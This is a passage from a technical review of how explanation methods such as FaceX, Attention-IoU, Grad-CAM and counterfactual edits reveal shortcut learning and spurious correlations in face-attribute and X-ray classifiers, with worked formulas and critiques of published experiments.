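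The network learns the easy cue first, and exponentially fast. It then classifies most examples correctly and with high confidence. These examples hardly change its weights any more, so further training does little to move it towards the true rule. If exceptions to the cue are rare enough, accuracy approaches 100 percent on the examples that follow the cue and zero on the others. This happens even when there is enough training data for the network to learn the true rule if the cue were absent.

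The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the lists get longer. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. In the calculation, the easy cue's contribution settles at $\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, which is the same log-odds weight as in the voting rule. The true feature then grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda)=2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

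This is about 0.40 if the cue is right 90 percent of the time and 0.09 if it is right 99 percent of the time, so the stronger correlation slows the true feature by a factor of more than four. The feature still overtakes the cue eventually. In the simulations with enough exceptions, some neurons learned the true rule while others kept the cue.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports that easier spurious features slow the learning of the core feature, which defines the label, and that the network retains the spurious features afterwards. It cites experiments in which ordinary training learned the harder feature as long as the correlation was imperfect.

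*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) also finds that shortcuts have an early advantage, but its theorems imply that training on small random batches eventually favours core features, while training on all the data at once favours shortcuts. This may be compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result, because their batches are very large (5,000 examples in their simulations) and their theorem covers a limited number of steps. If so, two classifiers trained on the same faces could rely on different cues and have different class-level summaries because of the batch size or the length of training.

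### When label correlations mislead

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari edited faces to lower one CelebA classifier's score and recorded how much other classifiers' scores changed. Male and Big_Nose are strongly correlated in both the labels and the predictions, but lowering one score hardly changed the other. The Pointy_Nose and Smiling scores moved together, even though their labels are only weakly correlated. An image generator produces these edits, so an edit meant for the nose could also have altered the mouth, which would make the Pointy_Nose and Smiling result less surprising.

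Zhang, Wang and Zhu had found a similar mismatch years before in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias* (2018). In images of two faces, they covered the mouth or replaced it with a different one. Their network's score for Wearing_Lipstick hardly changed, so for these faces the network must have been using evidence from other parts of the image.

To search for such problems across many attributes, they compared the evidence for each pair of attributes inside the network. For every training picture, they computed how strongly each value in an early layer affected an attribute's score, and kept only the values that helped to reproduce the score across pictures. This gives each attribute $i$ a list of weights $v_i$. The similarity of two lists is their cosine:

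$$\cos(v_i,v_j)=\frac{v_i\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

Suppose one attribute has weights of 3 on a pattern at the lips and 4 on a pattern at the eyes, and another has a weight of 3 on the lip pattern alone. The cosine between their weight vectors is 9/(5 × 3), or 0.6. The cosine is 1 for attributes that use the same evidence in the same direction, −1 for those that use it in opposite directions, and 0 for those that share no evidence.

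Zhang and colleagues specified how 597 pairs of CelebA attributes should be related. They marked 549 of these pairs, such as black hair and smiling, as unrelated. They considered a pair suspicious if its cosines over the training pictures were far from typical for pairs of its type. Wearing_Lipstick and Double_Chin were among the four attributes with the worst discrepancies, although the network's error rates for them, 8.1 and 4.5 percent, were below the average of 11.1 percent. Test accuracy didn't reveal the problem, probably because the test pictures had the same correlations as the training pictures.

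They also introduced correlations between ten pairs of attributes by removing 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the pictures in which the two labels differed. The discrepancy usually grew as they removed more, but very unevenly. A slight bias between Heavy_Makeup and Pointy_Nose had a large effect inside the network, while a slight bias between Male and Oval_Face had little effect. The strength of a label correlation is therefore a poor guide to how much a network relies on it.

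The most useful test was whether the suspicious pairs predicted mistakes. For each of the five worst pairs, Zhang and colleagues picked the rare combination of labels on which they expected the network to fail. Accuracy was 40.2 percent on those combinations and 73.8 percent on comparable ordinary pictures, a drop of 33.6 points. When they picked five combinations from the label counts alone, the drop was only 13.7 points, so looking inside the network added information that the counts could not provide.

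The method still depends on people's opinions about which attributes should be related. Zhang and colleagues were themselves unsure whether rosy cheeks are acceptable evidence for lipstick. They compared patterns in the first layer, which are mostly simple edges at particular positions, so a high cosine may only mean that the evidence for two attributes comes from the same part of the face.

### How FaceX builds its picture

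Sarridis and colleagues designed FaceX for cases such as the lipstick shortcut in a gender classifier. It produces a picture of one class instead of a number for each pair. FaceX first computes a Grad-CAM map for every test image, scaled from 0 to 1, and then divides each face into the 19 regions of CelebAMask-HQ. If a dataset has no masks for these regions, a separate model called FaRL predicts them.

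Sarridis and colleagues score a region in one image by the mean value of the map inside it, which they call Intersection over Region (IoR). Segment Attribution Tables start from the same mean, so IoR also favours small regions with concentrated evidence over large ones such as hair. The class-level score averages IoR over the images that contain the region, as in relative aggregation, so earrings count only in pictures that show them. FaceX then colours a schematic face by the 19 scores, from blue for the lowest to red for the highest.

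These colours show where the evidence is but not what it looks like, so FaceX adds image patches. It cuts every test picture into equal square patches and, for a given region, adds up the map values in the part of each patch that lies inside it. The published examples show each region's 20 patches with the highest totals. If a gender classifier uses blond hair, the patches for the hair region should be mostly blond.

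The patches narrow down which attribute the classifier might be using, but only those with the highest totals are shown. A row of smiling mouths with lipstick would fit either a classifier that uses smiles or one that uses lipstick. A matching row of mouths with low totals would help to distinguish the two.

### Can FaceX find a planted correlation?

Sarridis and colleagues selected CelebA training pictures so that one attribute matched gender or age 99 percent of the time. In the lipstick experiment, 99 percent of the women wore lipstick and 99 percent of the men did not. They tested each classifier on faces where the two labels were balanced, then checked how high the region connected with the planted attribute ranked among the 19.

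| Planted attribute | Expected region | Rank for gender | Rank for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Mouth | 1 | 1 |
| Wearing_Lipstick | Either lip | 1 | 1 |
| Wearing_Necklace | Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond_Hair | Hair | 3 | 2 |
| Wearing_Earrings | Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

The mean rank over the 12 experiments is 2.25. If the regions were ordered at random, the mean rank would be about 10 for a single region, or 6.7 for the higher-ranked of the two lips.

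Chance is a weak baseline, though, because some regions may rank high for any gender classifier. A classifier trained without the planted correlation is a better baseline. Sarridis and colleagues trained two such classifiers, one on ordinary CelebA and one on FairFace, a face dataset designed to be balanced by gender and race. They reported the ranks of five regions linked to the attributes that most often accompany gender in CelebA.

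| Region | Ordinary CelebA | CelebA with that region's attribute planted | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lips | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Earrings | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Skin | 7 | – | 7 |
| Hair | 18 | 3 | 16 |

The lips ranked first with or without the planted correlation, so their first place in the gender experiment is weak evidence that FaceX detected it. Necklaces and earrings each moved by one place. Hair provides stronger evidence, because it rose from 18th to third when blond hair became a reliable sign of gender. The test faces were not exactly the same in the two cases, but that is unlikely to explain a rise of 15 places. The rise also suggests that hair's low rank in the ordinary classifier was not just an effect of dividing by a large area, since hair ranked high under the same score when the training data made it useful.

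Sarridis and colleagues count the ordinary CelebA result as a success because four of the five regions ranked in the top seven. But three of the five also ranked in the top seven for the FairFace classifier, where earrings ranked even higher. Sarridis and colleagues treat the heat on earrings, necklaces and eyeglasses as a possible bias in FairFace too. The two classifiers differ most clearly on the lips, which fits the strong correlation between Male and Wearing_Lipstick in CelebA.

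With two attributes planted at once, the better-ranked region had a mean rank of 1.25 and the other 6.67, compared with about 6.7 and 13.3 for random orders. Both regions were in the top three in only four of the 12 experiments. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that a network tends to use only the easier cue if that is enough for accurate predictions.

If two independent cues are each right on 99 percent of faces, both are right on 98.01 percent and they disagree on 1.98 percent. Weighting the cues equally leaves a tie whenever they disagree, and guessing on the ties gives a total accuracy of 99 percent, the same as with one cue. The second cue therefore makes the classifier more confident without improving its accuracy, so a summary that works correctly would be expected to rank the second cue's region low.

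Sarridis and colleagues also introduced a correlation between gender and race in FairFace. The resulting FaceX picture highlighted the skin, and the patches mostly showed dark skin. Without the patches, the highlighting could have reflected stubble or make-up instead of skin color.

### What changed after debiasing

Another check is to discourage the classifier from using the planted cue and see whether the picture changes. Sarridis and colleagues did this for gender and blond hair with *FLAC* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023), a training method designed for data without labels for the unwanted attribute. A second network, trained to capture that attribute, estimates whether two faces share it. FLAC then concentrates on the pairs that a biased classifier gets wrong. It pulls the internal representations of a blond woman and a dark-haired woman closer, and pushes those of a blond woman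 and a blond man further apart.

The hair and eyebrows were among the hottest regions before FLAC and much cooler afterwards. This is the desired change, but the evidence is only two heatmaps, with no ranks and no accuracy for women without blond hair or men with it. FLAC's own CelebA test does not supply the missing evidence, because it predicted blond hair and treated gender as the unwanted attribute, rather than the reverse. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari provide some independent support for FLAC, since they used edited faces and detected weaker spurious correlations in models trained with it.

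### Reading a low rank

For the ranking test, Sarridis and colleagues assume that a classifier trained on a planted correlation relies on the planted region. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees this, but say they had no firmer ground truth. A region can rank low because FaceX missed the cue, or because the classifier used something else and FaceX reported that correctly. The two lowest ranks in the table probably have different causes.

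When earrings were the planted cue for gender, the lips were among the top regions. Sarridis and colleagues suspect that the classifier found lipstick easier to learn. Park and He found that earrings, lipstick, make-up and necklaces fall into the same cluster of CelebA attributes, so the women in the training set would often have also worn lipstick. Earrings were the more reliable cue by construction, so the voting rule would have favoured them. But earrings are small and hair can hide them, while the lips are in almost the same place in every aligned photograph. This fits the preference for larger shapes that Hermann and colleagues found.

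The age experiment makes this explanation more convincing. Earrings ranked first there, so the region score can pick them out. Lipstick was also a weaker competing cue, because its correlation with Young is only 0.252, according to Park and He. The earrings' fifth place in the gender experiment is therefore more likely to reflect how the classifier works than a failure of FaceX.

Eyeglasses are a harder case. For gender, the top regions were the eyes, eyebrows and nose, which lie behind or next to the glasses. Sarridis and colleagues point to the small number of positive training examples, 3,114 compared with 5,322 in the age experiment, where glasses ranked third. But a single Grad-CAM cell can cover part of a frame and part of an eyebrow, so the classifier may have used the glasses even though the heatmap highlighted neighbouring regions.

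Accuracy on the balanced test faces would have helped decide between these readings. A gender classifier that used only earrings should score about 50 percent on them, while one that used the lips should do much better, because balancing the earrings leaves most of the link between lipstick and gender in place. Sarridis and colleagues ran the classifiers on these faces but reported only the rankings, heatmaps and patches.

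## If two classes get similar pictures, do they share evidence?

A bright mouth in a FaceX picture can mean lipstick or a smile, so two classes with similar pictures may not share evidence. If the average maps for Smiling and Wearing_Lipstick both highlight the mouth, the model may use the same features for both attributes or different features that lie close together.

### Why two pictures can look alike

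Some attributes share visual evidence. A smile lifts the cheeks, so raised cheeks are reasonable evidence for both Smiling and High_Cheekbones. Correlated labels can lead a model to use shared evidence even without such a physical link. If a model predicts Wearing_Lipstick partly from signs of gender, its picture for Wearing_Lipstick will resemble its picture for Male.

Two attributes can also get the same picture without sharing any evidence, for example when their separate evidence is in the same part of the image. Suppose one channel responds to teeth and another to red lips, and on a certain face both have a value of 4 in the cell over the mouth and 0 everywhere else. If Smiling depends only on the teeth channel and Wearing_Lipstick only on the red-lips channel, Grad-CAM highlights the same cell for both.

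*Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* gives an example from real classifiers. On one face, three attribution methods highlighted the nose for both Pointy_Nose and Big_Nose. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari edit faces to lower one classifier's score, then divide the change in another classifier's score by the change in the first. This ratio, the relative change, is 1 if both scores fall equally and negative if the second score rises. When they lowered the Pointy_Nose score, the relative change for Big_Nose was −0.86. The two classifiers probably respond to the same shape in opposite ways, which a map of important pixels cannot show.

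Two classes may also get similar pictures because all the maps from a model share a pattern, such as a bright spot in the middle of the face. When one network predicts all the attributes, Grad-CAM builds every map from the same feature maps, so channels that are mostly active near the centre brighten the centre of many maps. The Tsetlin machine had a similar problem under its old learning rule. Shende and colleagues found no class-specific patterns in its picture for Wearing_Earrings, and its pictures were weakest for the rare attributes that it classified worst.

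The explanation method can also make the pictures for two classes look similar. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests guided backpropagation, which traces a class score back to the pixels and drops negative signals. For photographs with several labelled objects, it made one map per object and reduced each pixel to one of two values. Any two maps of the same photograph agreed on nearly all pixels. This measure exaggerates the similarity because blank pixels count as agreement. Two maps that each mark a different 5 percent of a photograph still agree on 90 percent of it. Maps for different classes can also differ in strength, but rescaling them for display hides that difference.

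However, some average maps of faces are brightest away from the centre. Park and He averaged Grad-CAM maps for Attractive over the 64 highest-scoring faces in each of four groups. The maps centred on the nose and mouth for young women, on the forehead and mouth for young men, and mostly on the upper forehead for older men. All the maps are for the same output of the same model, so the picture of a class can depend heavily on which faces are averaged.

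### How Attention-IoU compares two maps

Shende and colleagues compared their class pictures by eye. Serianni and colleagues developed Attention-IoU to express the similarity of two maps as a number. Ordinary intersection over union (IoU) divides the area two shapes share by the total area they cover together. It needs shapes with sharp edges, but attribution maps have graded values.

Attention-IoU first divides each map by its total, so that its values add up to 1. Writing $\hat M_1(p)$ and $\hat M_2(p)$ for the resulting values at pixel $p$, the score is

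$$\mathcal{B}(M_1,M_2)=\frac{\sum_p \hat M_1(p)\,\hat M_2(p)}{\sum_p\left(\frac{\hat M_1(p)+\hat M_2(p)}{2}\right)^2}$$

The numerator is large where both maps are bright. The denominator is the sum of squares of the average of the two maps and corresponds to their union. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no bright pixel in common score 0. Enlarging both maps by the same factor changes the numerator and denominator by the same proportion, so the score doesn't depend on whether the feature is large, like hair, or small, like an eye.

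Take two maps of four pixels, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The numerator is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average map is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0), whose squares add up to 0.375. The score is 0.25/0.375, or 0.67, while ordinary IoU gives 0.33 because the maps share one pixel out of three. For two evenly bright patches of equal size that share a fraction $s$ of their pixels, Attention-IoU equals $2s/(1+s)$, which gives these values:

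| Share of each patch that overlaps | Ordinary IoU | Attention-IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The two patches score 0.67 even though half of each lies outside the other. The overlap may come from a pattern common to all maps. If the second of the four pixels is the centre of the face and every map highlights it, two attributes with no evidence in common would still score 0.67.

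Dividing each map by its total also discards its strength, so a faint map and an intense one of the same shape score 1.

Serianni and colleagues use the formula in two ways. The heatmap score compares a target attribute $t$ with another attribute $p$, which is Male in all their tests. With $G_t(x_i)$ for the Grad-CAM map of attribute $t$ on image $x_i$, it is

$$\text{Heatmap score}(t,p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{B}\big(G_t(x_i),\,G_p(x_i)\big)$$

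The mask score compares the attribute's map with a region of the face, such as the mouth, that someone has outlined in the image. If $m_f(x_i)$ is the outline of region $f$, shrunk to the size of the map, then

$$\text{Mask score}(t,f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{B}\big(G_t(x_i),\,m_f(x_i)\big)$$

Both scores compare maps within each image before averaging, so the faces need not be aligned.

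The mask score can be low even when all the evidence lies inside the region. Suppose the hair covers four cells and all the map's weight is on one of them. The mask's value is 0.25 in each cell, and the score is only 0.57. A low mask score can mean the model uses only part of the region.

The heatmap score also doesn't distinguish evidence for an attribute from evidence against it, because the maps show support for whichever answer the model gave. On the face of a woman wearing lipstick, red lips can support "yes" for Wearing_Lipstick and "no" for Male, and both maps will highlight them, so negatively correlated attributes can get very similar maps. The Tsetlin class pictures leave out negative weights, so negative correlation makes them less similar.

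### The test on birds

Serianni and colleagues first tested the mask score on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The researchers varied the share of training birds on the matching background from 50 to 100 percent and trained 20 networks at each level. In the test pictures, the background matched the bird half the time.

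As the share rose from 50 to 100 percent, worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21. The mask score for the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and the score for the background rose. The pattern was much the same with EfficientNetV2-S, a different type of network. So the mask score moved in the right direction when the experimenters knew what the bias was.

Serianni and colleagues write that the mask score "almost exactly mirrors the proportional decrease" in worst-group accuracy, but the score fell by 42 percent while accuracy fell by 74 percent. The most biased networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0.21, far below chance for two classes, so they must have classified images in that group mostly by the background. Their maps still had a mask score of 0.42 for the bird. The coarse grid may be part of the reason. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a picture 224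 pixels wide, so many cells contain both bird and background.

This experiment did not test the heatmap score, on which most of the CelebA findings depend. Testing it in a similar way would have needed a second classifier to tell land from water. As the bias grew, the second classifier's heatmaps should have become more like the bird classifier's.

### From birds to faces

For CelebA, Serianni and colleagues used the 30,000 pictures in CelebAMask-HQ and again trained 20 networks, now with the larger ResNet-50. Seventeen attributes have a matching region, such as the mouth for Wearing_Lipstick. Across these attributes, the mask score did not closely follow worst-group accuracy for groups that combine the attribute with Male. It was also unrelated to average precision, which measures how well the model ranks faces with the attribute above faces without it.

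They explain the difference from Waterbirds by the many connections among CelebA's attributes, which keep any single correlation from determining the errors. The Waterbirds comparison also changed only the bias, while the CelebA comparison used different tasks, some of which are harder than others whatever the bias. The regions also vary in size and shape, which affects the mask score.

They then computed the heatmap score between each attribute and Male. The score generally rose with the MCC between the model's predictions for the attribute and for Male. This trend is not independent evidence that label correlation caused the overlap, because two outputs that use the same features will tend to have similar maps and correlated predictions.

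The table gives the cases they discuss most. The last column converts each heatmap score into the overlap of two evenly bright patches of equal size. This overlap is only a guide, since real heatmaps are not evenly bright.

| Attribute | Absolute MCC with Male | Heatmap score | Equivalent overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing_Lipstick | 0.88 | 0.94 | 89% |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 | 75% |
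| Blond_Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 | 56% |
| Wavy_Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 | 48% |
| Black_Hair | – | 0.63 | 46% |

Black_Hair has the lowest score of any attribute, but 0.63 is still far from zero. This could be because the model uses some signs of gender to recognise black hair, or because all its maps have a pattern in common. An attribute with randomly assigned labels would have provided a baseline, but Serianni and colleagues do not report one. With EfficientNetV2-S, the upward trend remained and the five attributes they highlight (all in the table except Black_Hair) kept their relative positions. The results are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to ResNet-50, but co-location would affect both networks.

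### Lipstick

The maps for Wearing_Lipstick covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. The only notable difference from the maps for Male was a slightly higher mask score for the mouth. Serianni and colleagues suggest that the strong correlation between the two labels leads the model to use features that indicate gender.

Similar maps could also come from different features in the same places, but the faces edited by Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari make shared features more likely. In their classifiers, lowering the Wearing_Lipstick score raised the Male score (a relative change of −0.41), and lowering the Male score raised the Wearing_Lipstick score by almost as much (−0.39).

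The two classifiers may share evidence of make-up in general. When the edits lowered the Wearing_Lipstick score, the Heavy_Makeup score fell even more, with a relative change of 1.26, so the edits probably removed more than lip colour. John and colleagues had already found signs that a gender classifier used eye make-up. If a lipstick classifier uses it too, the maps for both attributes would highlight the eyes.

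### Eyeglasses

Eyeglasses has a high heatmap score for an attribute with an MCC of only 0.26. Its maps highlighted the eyes, eyebrows and nose, and the maps for Male also highlighted the eyes and eyebrows. Most faces in the collection have no glasses, so the score mainly compares evidence for "no glasses" with evidence about gender, and bare eyes and eyebrows could provide both.

Serianni and colleagues suspected that Male and Eyeglasses depend on different features in the same place. To test this, they trained new gender classifiers, some only on faces with glasses and others only on faces without. They reasoned that if the two attributes depended on the same features, the maps for Male would stay on the eyes in both cases. The maps centred on the eyes without glasses but moved to the mouth with glasses, which they attribute to the glasses hiding features that the classifier needs. They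 conclude that the two attributes depend on different features.

The classifiers trained on faces without glasses provide the better evidence. They still used the eyes, so there must be other evidence of gender there. The shift to the mouth is harder to interpret, because glasses cannot help to tell men from women when everyone in the training set wears them. A classifier that had used glasses as a sign of a man would stop doing so, and its maps might move away from the eyes for that reason. The experiment shows that the high score could arise because the two classes have different evidence in the same place, but the original model may also have used glasses as weak evidence for Male.

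The classifiers trained on faces with glasses also had much less data. In the duplicate faces that Wu and colleagues collected, fewer than 5 percent of the labels indicate glasses. At that rate, CelebAMask-HQ would contain about 1,400 pictures of people with glasses.

### Moustaches

Faces labelled Mustache are usually also labelled Male, but many faces labelled Male are not labelled Mustache, so Serianni and colleagues split the test faces by these labels. The heatmap score was 0.94 on faces not labelled Male, 0.84 on faces labelled both Male and Mustache, and 0.82 on faces labelled Male but not Mustache.

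They think the model relies heavily on gender when predicting whether a woman has a moustache. This makes sense because evidence that a face is a woman's is nearly always enough to predict "no". For a man's face, the model needs evidence about the moustache itself. The overall score of 0.90 does not show this difference.

Using absolute outputs does not explain why women's faces scored higher. If the model is correct, both answers are "no" for a woman's face and "yes" for the face of a man with a moustache. The maps show evidence for matching answers in both cases, yet the scores differ by 0.10.

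Labelling errors might help explain why men with and without moustaches had such similar scores. Wu and colleagues checked samples of the labels and found a moustache on about 7 percent of the faces labelled without one, and no moustache on nearly 10 percent of those labelled with one. In CelebA, 4.1 percent of faces have the Mustache label, so 1,000 faces would include about 37 moustaches labelled correctly and 68 labelled as absent. The disagreement with the labels may be partly about definition, such as whether stubble counts, but the "men without moustaches" probably include many men with some hair on the upper lip.

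### Blond and wavy hair

Blond_Hair and Wavy_Hair both describe hair, and their MCCs with Male are similar (0.34 and 0.37). Their heatmap scores differ more (0.72 and 0.65), mainly because the maps for Blond_Hair put more weight on the area around the eyes.

One explanation Serianni and colleagues considered is that the Wavy_Hair labels may be less consistent, which would make the maps less useful. The model's normalised average precision was 0.80 for Wavy_Hair and 0.96 for Blond_Hair. Checks by Wu and colleagues support the idea that the labels are less consistent. Their two annotators disagreed about wavy hair on 299 of 1,000 faces and about blond hair on 101. In CelebA's own labels, 441 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces had conflicting values for wavy hair, compared with 112 for blond hair.

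The other explanation is a confounder that CelebA does not label and that correlates with both the hair attribute and Male. To look for one, Serianni and colleagues retrained the model on subsets of the data in which the MCC between the hair label and Male ranged from −0.5 to −0.1.

For example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 faces are male and 200 are blond. At an MCC of −0.5, none of the blond faces are male, while at −0.1, 80 of them are. If the model's use of gender depends on the correlation in the labels, the heatmap score should fall as the MCC moves towards zero.

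Kendall's tau measures the relationship by comparing every pair of results. It is 1 if the higher score always goes with the stronger correlation, 0 if it does so only half the time, and −1 if it never does. For Wavy_Hair, tau was 0.785, so about 89 percent of the pairs were in the expected order. For Blond_Hair, tau was 0.007, and the score did not change significantly.

They conclude that Blond_Hair may have an unlabelled confounder that would keep the model biased even if the labels were rebalanced. If so, debiasing methods that rebalance the data might not work well for this attribute, which is widely used to test such methods.

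A flat line could also mean that the heatmap score missed a change in the model, because the score records only where the evidence lies. Blond people often have light eyebrows, so eyebrow colour could be real evidence for blond hair, while eyebrow shape and eye make-up could be evidence of gender. If the model stopped using signs of gender to recognise blond hair but kept using eyebrow colour, its maps might hardly change. The high score for Blond_Hair would then be partly due to co-location, as with Eyeglasses.

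Perhaps the blond classifier never relied much on gender. In a separate CelebA model, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari found that lowering Blond_Hair hardly affected Male (a relative change of −0.052). If the same was true of the model that Serianni and colleagues used, weakening the correlation would have had little effect.

The experiment also changed more than the correlation, because the subsets had the same total size but not fixed shares of blond faces or of men. The heatmap score compares the maps for Blond_Hair and Male, and retraining can change both. If they changed in the same way, the score could stay the same even though the model had changed. Since the MCC never reached zero, gender remained a slightly useful cue in every subset.

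The response of Wavy_Hair shows that the score can detect an effect of label correlation in at least one hair attribute. The level of the score appears to be a poor measure of this dependence, because Wavy_Hair had one of the lowest scores in the table and still responded clearly to the labels. Retraining is more informative because it compares an attribute with itself, so region size and task difficulty stay nearly the same.

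### High cheekbones and smiles

Serianni and colleagues compared attributes only with Male, so they give no score for High_Cheekbones and Smiling, the pair whose class pictures looked alike in Shende and colleagues' study. The best evidence about this pair comes from edited faces.

When Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari lowered the Smiling score, the High_Cheekbones score fell by nearly as much, with a relative change of 0.90. For example, if Smiling fell by 0.6, High_Cheekbones might fall by 0.54. The Male and Bushy_Eyebrows scores did not change, so the edits did not disturb every classifier. This is strong evidence that the High_Cheekbones classifier responds to something that changes with a smile. A common pattern in the maps could not produce this result, and separate features that lie close together could produce it only if the edit changed both.

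The reverse edit, lowering High_Cheekbones, changed Smiling by only 0.04 as much. The edit may have lowered the cheekbone score without changing the smile. The range of the scores may also have contributed. On a broad grin, the Smiling score is so close to 1 that small changes hardly lower it, and on an unsmiling face it is already close to 0. Still, the dependence appears to run mainly from smiles to High_Cheekbones. Attention-IoU could not have shown this, because it gives the same number whichever attribute comes first.

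The labels may explain why. *Exploring Correlations in Multiple Facial Attributes through Graph Attention Network* (2018) suggests that people are more likely to see high cheekbones on someone who is smiling, which may have introduced errors into the labels. *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) measures how inconsistent a model's predictions were across CelebA photographs of the same person, and reports a score of 24.39 for High_Cheekbones, compared with 6.95 for Male and 7.06 for Attractive. Rarity is unlikely to explain the difference, because all three attributes are fairly evenly divided between "yes" and "no" in the duplicates that Wu and colleagues checked. Changes in expression may explain it, since a person's bone structure stays the same from one photograph to the next.

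It remains unclear whether the classifiers rely on raised cheeks or use the mouth instead, because removing a smile changes both. Replacing only the mouth, as Zhang and colleagues did when they studied lipstick, would help separate the two. If a classifier's High_Cheekbones score fell while the cheeks stayed the same, that classifier would be using the mouth.

Nobody has run even the first kind of edit on the Tsetlin machine. Co-location is less likely to explain its similar class pictures, because they show colours and patterns, and different patterns in the same place would usually look different. Poor learning could also make pictures similar, as it did for Mustache and Goatee under the old rule. However, poor learning mainly affected rare attributes in the 40-attribute experiment, while High_Cheekbones and Smiling are common and the seven-attribute machine classified its labels well on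 average. Shared clauses remain the most likely explanation, although they could describe raised cheeks, a smiling mouth or both.

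## Do explanations reveal a bias that nobody named in advance?

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers had a particular bias in mind from the start. Pfau and colleagues suspected ink before they scored it, Hinns and Martens put the watermark on their list of parts, and Sarridis and colleagues knew which attribute they had planted. Someone auditing an unfamiliar face classifier has no such list and must notice something odd in the explanations, without being misled when they mark features that the classifier ignores.

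### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a bias that nobody named in advance. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

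They trained networks on hand X-rays to estimate bone age in five stages, on knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and on photographs of ten dog breeds. To plant a correlation, they added a cue to the pictures of one class. The cue was a text tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

A planted correlation does not guarantee reliance, so they checked each model $f$ by intervention. They took pictures $x$ that the model did not assign to the cue's class $j$, added the cue $c$, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

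$$\text{spurious score}=P\big(f(x+c)=j\,\big|\,f(x)\neq j\big)$$

If 180 of 200 such X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag appears, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as relying on a cue if it scored above 0.85. They called a model normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class. A normal model may still respond slightly to the tag, because the score only counts changed answers.

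They made attribution maps with four methods. The simplest uses the gradient of the class score at each pixel. SmoothGrad averages these maps over noisy copies of the picture. Integrated Gradients sums the gradients along a path from a baseline picture, often all black, to the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two pictures. The fourth method is guided backpropagation.

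They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

The test for a known cue compares a map from a model that relies on the tag with an ideal map that marks only the tag, both for a tagged picture. The test for an unknown cue assumes that the engineer has only untagged pictures, and compares the relying model's maps of these with those of a normal model, which ignores the tag. If the maps are very similar, they give the engineer no reason to be suspicious. The test for false alarms compares the normal model's map of a tagged picture with the relying model's map and with the ideal one. High similarity here means that the tag looks important even though the normal model ignores it.

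The table gives the mean similarities for the tag in hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm, against relying model's map | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag almost as clearly for models that ignored it as for models that relied on it. Across the three datasets and four methods, the maps of the model that relied on the tag matched the ideal map better in 11 of 12 cases, with a median advantage of 0.08. The exception was gradient maps for dog breeds, where the model that ignored the tag had the better match (0.76 against 0.71). A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it, unless the map can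 be compared with another model's.

The figures for the unknown cue are harder to interpret. Except for guided backpropagation, the methods produced maps that were only weakly similar between the two models, which by the definition above should help the engineer. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods fail when the cue is unknown. They may be right, because maps from two separately trained networks could differ this much for reasons unrelated to the tag. Comparing two normal models would show how much difference is ordinary. The engineer also has only one model, so a difference from another model's map helps only if the engineer's own map looks wrong.

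Blur was much harder to detect. Even when the researchers knew about it, the similarity to the ideal map was between 0.13 and 0.35. This may be partly because the ideal map for a blurred background presumably marks the whole background, and few attribution maps spread their scores so evenly. The exact figures for blur are uncertain, because a table in the appendix gives values from 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays.

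### Concepts and training examples

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not mark pixels. One of them, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user chooses. The user collects pictures that show the concept, and a simple classifier learns to separate the network's internal representations of these pictures from those of other pictures. This gives a direction that represents the concept. TCAV then checks whether moving a picture's representation in that direction raises the class score.

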